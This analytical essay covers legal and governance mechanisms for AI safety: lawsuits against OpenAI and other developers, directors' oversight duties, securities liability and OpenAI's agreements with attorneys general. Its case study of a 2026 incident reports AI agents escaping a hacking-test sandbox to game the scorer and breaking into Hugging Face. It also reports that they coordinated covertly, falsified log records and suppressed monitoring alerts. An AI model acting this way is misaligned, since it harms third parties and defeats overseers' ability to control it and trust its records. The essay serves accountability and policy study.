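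The private lawsuits against OpenAI are mostly about what ChatGPT told people. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, counted seven new product liability suits against the company in one month, all for psychological harm to users. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further and asked a court to control how OpenAI develops its models.

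Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, among other things. Much of the case concerns harm to children, but part alleges a real version of the skipped test. According to PPC Land (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat a Google announcement by one day, cutting months of planned safety evaluation to about a week, and that management overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The state quotes an employee who complained that colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

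Even if Florida proves this, its negligence claim will fail unless it connects the shortened testing to particular injuries. Its deception claims are easier in this respect because they concern what OpenAI told the public about safety.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model "without independent third-party guardrails and approval", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting the product's safety. The state wrote that Altman and other executives had asked "to tie them to the mast", referring to their calls for government action to slow AI down.

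The first of these orders would give an outsider a veto like the one a research ethics board has over a risky study. But someone would still have to choose the outsider, decide what to test and pay for the work, and a judge in rural Highlands County would have to settle any disputes.

OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. This is a reasonable objection to the policy, but a weak legal defence if OpenAI itself broke Florida's laws. The company could also argue that a Florida judge shouldn't regulate research in California, and that a ban on developing models has little to do with the harm ChatGPT allegedly did to children.

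OpenAI also pointed out that it had already paused training its most capable models. It announced the pause on the Friday before the state filed its motion, so the motion didn't cause the pause, although the June lawsuit may have added to the pressure. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times.

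### The eight states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states' attorneys general, who come from both parties, accuse the company of misleading users about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure these models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

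The states don't have to show injury the way a private claimant would, because their attorneys general can enforce consumer protection law on the public's behalf. The order on self-improving models would be harder to enforce. There is no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values, so a judge couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had obeyed. Taken literally, the order might ban such research altogether. The eight courts could also define alignment differently, even though OpenAI trains one set of models for the whole country.

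A narrower order would be easier to defend, such as one requiring outside tests and human approval before a model changes its successor's training. The allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters when the states filed.

### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

On 12 November, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable Education Fund and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate injunction barring each company from building or deploying any system more capable than its most advanced current model. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research autonomously, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*.

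The suit makes one claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private claimants can't get damages under this law, but they can seek an injunction against a practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: deploying systems that hack other people's computers, deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, letting AI systems improve themselves, and developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence at all.

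The groups argue that all this amounts to a public nuisance. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them in some special way, but the Unfair Competition Law may let the groups avoid that rule. They also cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously.

The groups' first serious problem may be standing, the right to bring the case at all. Since 2004, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that the unfair practice cost it money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. That could be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue an insurer on the grounds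 that the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. But each group will have to show that it spent resources because of these companies' conduct, and not just on preparing the lawsuit or on its usual advocacy.

The groups also need to persuade a judge that the danger is serious enough to justify a freeze. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites evidence that models act without permission, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian health database. It also quotes warnings from the companies' own executives, who will find it awkward to deny that the risk is real. This evidence doesn't show that the next model will cause a catastrophe, but one executive's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really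 badly" makes the request sound less extreme.

The developers could argue that California already chose how to handle these risks when it passed SB 53, which doesn't ban stronger models. California judges sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to decide complicated questions of economic policy, and whether to freeze AI development is such a question. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at mathematics but worse at hacking.

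A narrower suit could use the same law to enforce a safety framework. If a developer skipped a test that its framework required, a private group might argue that violating SB 53 is an unlawful business practice and ask a court to order the test. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the statute doesn't clearly rule out such an order. The group would still have to show that the skipped test cost it money or property, and no court has yet ruled on this argument.

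By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response to the nonprofits' suit and no court had ruled on it. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for the opposite reason. They allege that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the users are right, developers who want to slow down together may need a court or legislature to order it.

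## Directors' duties, investors' claims and charity regulators

When a developer loses a lawsuit over a skipped test, the company pays the damages, usually without any contribution from its directors. But corporate law lets shareholders sue the directors themselves if the directors ignored the danger. The relevant law is mostly Delaware's, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

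### The duty of oversight

Delaware directors have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them and to heed those reports. The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it.

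Most of these claims fail because a shareholder has to prove bad faith, which means showing that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties and weren't just careless. William Allen, the judge in the Caremark case, called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

The procedure is also hard. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders must either ask the board to sue or show that at least half of the directors couldn't fairly decide whether to sue. A suit that shareholders bring on the company's behalf is called a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Their complaint must give specific facts before they have access to discovery, so they mostly have to find those facts in board minutes and papers. Delaware law lets them inspect these records if they have a good reason.

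In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court found that board minutes were enough evidence for a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to go ahead. The Texas company had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. It recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. Managers had received warnings from tests and inspectors for years, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors argued that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers told them about operations in general. The court rejected this defence because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the board needed its own way of hearing about it.

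Two years later, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's directors after the 737 MAX crashes. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the board. If so, the Boeing engineers who feared retaliation had nobody above management to tell. The directors had also treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem.

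The Boeing case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid this to the company, and the directors paid nothing themselves. The sum was about 1% of the more than $20 billion that grounding the aircraft cost Boeing. The other terms may have mattered more. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, to keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate, and to report publicly on safety every year. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for the engineers who certify aircraft on the government's behalf.

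### A safety committee that hears little

Suppose the board of the developer with the outdated biological-weapons test has a safety committee. It meets twice a year and looks at management's slides, which don't mention the test. After the poisoning, the company pays large damages and a shareholder sues the directors.

A shareholder who sued an AI developer's directors for failing to oversee its safety procedures would probably lose. The closest case is about SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers used to reach as many as 18,000 customers. Its board had given responsibility for cybersecurity to a committee, but the shareholders alleged that the full board heard nothing about it in the two years before the attack. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022. He held that a poor reporting system wasn't evidence of bad faith and that the directors hadn't let the company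 break any law.

The duty of oversight gives directors a strong reason to create a safety committee but a much weaker reason to make it effective. Anthropic already has such a committee, so a shareholder could hardly claim that its directors had set up no safety oversight. The committee's members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in The Standard.

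SB 53 weakens the other part of SolarWinds' defence. Before the law, a court would probably have treated a breach of company policy as a business decision. A large developer that skips a test its framework requires now breaks Californian law, and checking that the company obeys the law is the core of directors' duty of oversight.

SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know. If the engineer uses the anonymous channel, her report has to reach them within about three months, while they can still withdraw the model. Directors who read the report and did nothing would be in much the same position as the board of Clovis Oncology, a small drug company with one promising cancer drug. The drug's trial protocol required the company to count only confirmed responses to treatment. Shareholders alleged that the directors saw reports showing that managers were also counting unconfirmed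 ones, and a judge let their case proceed in 2019.

Directors have to act on warnings they receive but are fairly safe if their committee receives only vague slides, so a board that thinks mainly about lawsuits might prefer the slides. Delaware law partly offsets this incentive by extending the duty to executives. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a judge held that officers must also report serious problems in their own area, so Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer couldn't keep a skipped test from the board without risking liability.

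### False statements to investors

Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about whether they ran a safety test, but it doesn't require anyone to run one. Its fraud rules also cover private share sales, though a public offering adds many more potential claimants and a stricter kind of liability.

Anthropic took this step on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It had priced about 980 million of them at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over any important false statement or omission in the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors are liable too, unless they investigated reasonably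 and believed the statement was true.

If the company had written that it tests the final version of every model, and its share price fell to $60 when investors learned that it had skipped the test, buyers could claim up to $23 a share. If they held all 980 million shares, they could claim up to about $22.5 billion, or 22,500 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying that much would be an expected loss of about $22.5 million, more than the $20 million that the company saved by skipping the test.

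The real figure would probably be much lower. The company doesn't have to pay for any part of the fall that had another cause, and buyers recover nothing under section 11 unless the price drops below $83. The shares opened at $111.50, so a drop from there to $90 would give buyers no claim under that section. They could still sue for fraud, but they would have to show that the company lied knowingly or recklessly.

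After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already found a safety problem with the MCAS software. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its safety claims, both without admitting wrongdoing.

Anthropic tried to protect itself with warnings. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that its safeguards are adequate. It warned that safeguards could also be out of date or accidentally disabled, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also said that its models might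 develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

An investor who has read these warnings can't easily claim that he wasn't told AI was dangerous. But a warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a suit to proceed against Google's parent company, which had warned that privacy problems could hurt its business but hadn't mentioned a serious one it had already found. By the same logic, a developer could mislead investors by warning that it "may" fail to complete a safety test when it has already skipped one.

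Vague promises carry much less legal risk for the company than precise ones. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also promised not to bend to business or political pressure. A shareholder would have to prove that Amodei didn't mean this, or that the company was already doing something else. A statement such as "we ran the three-week test on the final model" is easier to challenge because it can be checked against a log. Securities law therefore gives companies the same reason as SB 53 to avoid precise commitments, and that reason is stronger if they have public shareholders.

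The SEC's staff review a registration statement before a company sells securities, but they are poorly placed to notice a missing safety test. In The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared seven drafts of Anthropic's registration statement and inferred that the staff had made the company cut boasts about its growth and explain its revenue figures. He describes no similar change to its safety claims.

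OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, but Altman has since signalled that the company won't go ahead while the safety risks are growing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### Lost profit and harm to other people

Shareholders sue over their own losses, and most of the people a model endangers are not shareholders. If victims seldom recover their losses, the company in the invented case profits on average by skipping the test, and its shareholders have no loss to sue over unless something goes wrong.

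Many investors own shares in hundreds of companies, including some that an AI disaster would damage, but this doesn't strengthen their claims against an AI developer's directors. A Meta shareholder argued that Meta's directors had pursued profit at the expense of the wider economy and so of his other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024 because directors owe shareholders duties only as shareholders in the company they direct.

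Shareholders could even sue a developer for being too careful. If it shelved a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and its share price fell by a tenth, they could claim that it had hidden how much it was willing to give up for safety. Anthropic prepared for this by warning that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi argues that Anthropic still understates in the filing how much it would give up for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors may be less prepared for an expensive pause than the warning suggests.

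Delaware directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. This rule is an exception to the objection about lost profit, which is otherwise mostly right. A judge applied the rule in 2011 to the directors of Massey Energy, a coal company that had fought its safety regulators for years before an explosion killed 29 miners. So a board that agreed to skip a test required under SB 53 couldn't defend itself by arguing that shareholders profited. The directors might not owe much, though, because damages depend on what the company lost.

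### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company can find it hard to justify a decision that permanently costs shareholders money. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

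This protects directors who want to delay a launch, but does much less to compel a delay when they don't want one. A scholar of nonprofits points out in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the board decides how to weigh the interests. If the directors are informed and have no personal stake in the decision, a court will overturn it only if no sensible person could have approved it. A board that launched a model based on an outdated test could say that the model would help doctors and that the earlier result was reassuring.

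People whom the company endangers can't sue over the balance either. Only shareholders can, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares, which was about $19 billion worth at Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. The listing therefore gave thousands more investors the right to sue, including any who care more about safety than about returns. The directors still only have to meet the same very lenient standard.

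Investors will probably have more influence in court than at a shareholders' meeting. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors. It also nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. In the same article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says the trust may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

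### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities and can act without showing that anyone lost money. They have power over OpenAI because it began as a charity and a nonprofit still controls it. When the company restructured in October 2025, California and Delaware agreed not to object if it met certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out California's conditions.

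The memorandum goes further than public benefit law on safety and security issues. On these issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". In the invented case, they could not take the $20 million cost of delay into account. An executive who wanted to launch could still argue that humanity would benefit from having the model sooner. The memorandum also doesn't define a "safety and security" issue.

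The memorandum also strengthens the board's Safety and Security Committee. Without it, the committee could review a launch, but management would not have to wait for the review. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model is below every risk threshold in OpenAI's rules. These powers resemble a research ethics board's veto. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change, so it can't withdraw them quietly.

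The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the operating company's board but can attend all its meetings. He receives the information the board regularly receives and any other safety information it is given. This helps if management informs the board, but if the product lead hides the outdated test from the directors, this clause gives Kolter no right to see it. The committee could still ask for the test records as part of its own review.

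Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing to freeze AI development, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

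Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He also said that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. Management may have accepted them because it respects the committee, or because they were short and did little harm to the business.

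The coalition found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members all work part-time. But the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could therefore have its own engineers reading test logs, and if it has none, that is probably because its members haven't insisted.

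Nearly all the committee's members also sit on the operating company's board. Both states wanted more separation between the two boards. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the operating company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ten months into that year, the coalition reported that OpenAI hadn't named the second such director. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, would qualify if he serves only on the nonprofit's board.

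### How the attorneys general could enforce them

If OpenAI broke the memorandum, California's attorney general could take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty, so he would mostly be asking for an order requiring OpenAI to comply. He would have a strong case if the committee told OpenAI to hold a model back and the chief executive released it anyway. A judge would need only the committee's decision and the release date, and wouldn't have to decide whether the model was safe.

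The case would be much weaker if the committee had never objected, because the memorandum allows the committee to stop a launch but never requires it to. The attorney general could still accuse the nonprofit's directors of neglecting their duties to the charity, but, like a shareholder, he would face judges who are reluctant to punish directors for a poor decision made in good faith.

He also made his approval of the restructuring depend on OpenAI having given him accurate information. If it hadn't, he could in theory reopen the deal. But investors have put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI since then, so a court would hesitate to undo it. Threatening to reopen the deal is also too extreme to be much use when OpenAI has skipped a single test.

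He might not hear about the test. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. OpenAI has to give him 21 days' notice before certain big changes, such as a sale of the company or a new mission. But nothing requires it to tell him that the safety committee asked for a delay, or that management launched a model without asking the committee. Members of the public can't enforce the memorandum themselves, so enforcement depends on his interest in the subject.

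Both attorneys general have at least sounded interested. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In September 2026, Politico reported that California's, Rob Bonta, was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Shopifreaks' summary of the story, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), notes that Bonta had signed the agreement requiring a committee to review each model's safety. In November he sued both the nonprofit and the company, but neither of the two claims that IBTimes UK describes was for breach of the memorandum.

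## The 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of both mechanisms

In July 2026, OpenAI ran its models as agents inside a sandbox for a safety test of how well they could hack. Hundreds of the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed any public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

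The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among these 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research group Redwood, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes unintentionally rewarded similar cheating during training.

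Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this, and the company's own controls were supposed to keep them off the internet.

### The sequence of events

Most of the dates up to 25 July come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off, and on-call staff let the test continue |
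| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alarm and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
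| August | OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks; fifteen attorneys general write to the company; Alabama subpoenas it |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
| September | California announces a formal investigation; OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| Around 1 October | California serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues |

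Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack. It did not know who the attacker was when it reported the break-in to law enforcement and published what it knew, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the incident almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. The alarm two days later went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI made the connection only when it compared its evidence with Hugging Face's, and might have taken much longer without that help.

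### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had three chances to act before the attack. The messages that a team noticed in May were on an improvised message board, which agents were using to share information even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. A month later, on-call staff traced the alarm to a hacking test in which agents were also using an improvised message board. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the staff who repaired it found that agents had taken control of it. The staff closed the gaps they knew about, but the agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

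The rule was clear enough, and people detected breaches of it more than once, so enforcement must have failed at a later step. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July or see how much it mattered. Its team had seen the board almost six weeks earlier. The report doesn't explain why that observation never reached the leaders.

The on-call staff in June had the relevant facts but judged that the test could go on. Their decision is understandable, because a test of hacking skills produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking, and someone who stopped the test at every alarm would never finish it. But the model was very capable, and as far as OpenAI's report shows, the staff had no rule for when to stop. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test. It concedes that "some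 early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had deliberately turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to its commercial products, as it usually does when it measures hacking ability. The test also ran without the instructions and the separate reviewing model that OpenAI uses in its products to keep agents within bounds. In experiments after the attack, the ordinary product settings made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task.

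This makes the sandbox and the monitoring more important, because they are the remaining safeguards. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mostly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI tested its detectors on an attack it had already studied, and the next attack may look different.

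Two OpenAI employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring before the attack, according to the New York Times report that DT Next reprinted. After the attack, the company admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. So OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that nobody could have foreseen the gap.

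### What OpenAI's review bodies did

In OpenAI's report on the weeks before the attack, on-call staff and incident responders made all the decisions described. The report does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee playing any part in those weeks. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company's review process mostly covers releases.

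The group might have had grounds to step in anyway. AI safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Reaching that level can trigger a halt under OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached it.

Both bodies appear in OpenAI's account of what followed the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing its review. The technical report adds that the investigation and planned repairs have been "subject to review" through the company's safety governance, but it doesn't say what either body asked for or changed. The teams handling the incident reported to executives, and the report doesn't name anyone who ordered the pauses.

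The pauses were substantial. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked anyone from starting new ones the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but six days later they found another copy still running. A review body can order a halt quickly, but carrying it out requires people who know where all the copies are. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still delaying the release of Astra when the company published its report.

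### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, examine what its agents had done. They worked at the company's offices for six days. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when they said the data was incomplete. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined, making it look as if they had run a different command. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. The falsification also matters to later investigators, because the logs are the best evidence of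 what happened.

METR did not investigate OpenAI's handling of the incident, its planned fixes or the earlier incidents during training, all of which were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

In an unusually honest footnote, METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders next time, a problem any invited investigator faces. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The footnote suggests that readers should trust the report on what the agents did but look elsewhere for a judgment on the people who ran the test.

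METR later called for independent investigations of root causes that would also assess whether a developer's planned fixes would work. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Pressure from outside

Hugging Face was the injured party with the most obvious claim, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm. He asked it for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes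 that the EU's AI Act already requires part of this.

State officials were less friendly. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that such testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the company "released" an experimental model. This is wrong, because the model mainly responsible for the attack never left the company's research systems. The error suggests that officials will need technical help to supervise testing.

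OpenAI had already stopped the test when the letter came, so its demand to preserve documents probably mattered most. A company that destroys evidence after such a demand faces serious consequences if a case reaches court. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further and ordered OpenAI to hand over records under the state's law on deceptive trade practices.

California did not sign the letter and ran its own investigation. When it served its subpoena, the California Department of Justice said it was looking into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI more broadly. Attorney General Rob Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

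### California's complaint

Bonta's suit makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. In the first, California mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission.

California's accusation of deception is that OpenAI assured people that testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs of agents escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. "Constant oversight" is a factual claim, and OpenAI has admitted that it didn't monitor all its research. A court will still have to decide whether the company's exact words were likely to deceive people.

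Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR reports is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The figure is hard to interpret because, as IBTimes UK points out, these are incidents the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. One of the more serious allegations is that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

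The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office says the company hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. If that's true, the subpoena has only partly worked, though a judge can now order OpenAI to answer. A few weeks before the state made the allegation about employees, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons that are still in dispute.

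The nuisance claim requires a continuing danger, because a court can't order a company to prevent an attack that is over. California therefore uses the other incidents to argue that the risk is growing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. OpenAI had published its plan to monitor them better more than a month earlier.

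California wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. Those profits will be hard to calculate, since OpenAI never sold the model that led the attack. A court might have to estimate how much the company saved by leaving out monitoring, or how much it earned by releasing other models sooner.

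### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

Neither claim is brought under SB 53, California's law for frontier AI developers, which is surprising for the first big Californian case over AI testing. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the "unlawful" practices covered by its first claim.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI didn't clearly break SB 53. The attack fell outside the law's reporting rule, and OpenAI's published framework covers internal models in only some cases. The company may never have promised to monitor every test, in which case failing to do so wouldn't breach a commitment.

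SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state only has to show that the public was likely to be deceived. That law also lets the state obtain a court order changing how the company works, which SB 53 does not.

Money probably wasn't the reason, since SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the $2,500 per violation that California is seeking here.

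### Counting violations

The $2,500 applies to each violation and to each defendant. California has named two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, and has kept the option of adding others. The total depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as one violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 |
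| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| An event in Hugging Face's records of the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| A person misled by a safety claim (invented number) | 100,000 | $250 million |

A developer with revenue of $40 billion a year earns $200,000 in less than three minutes and $42.5 million in just over nine hours.

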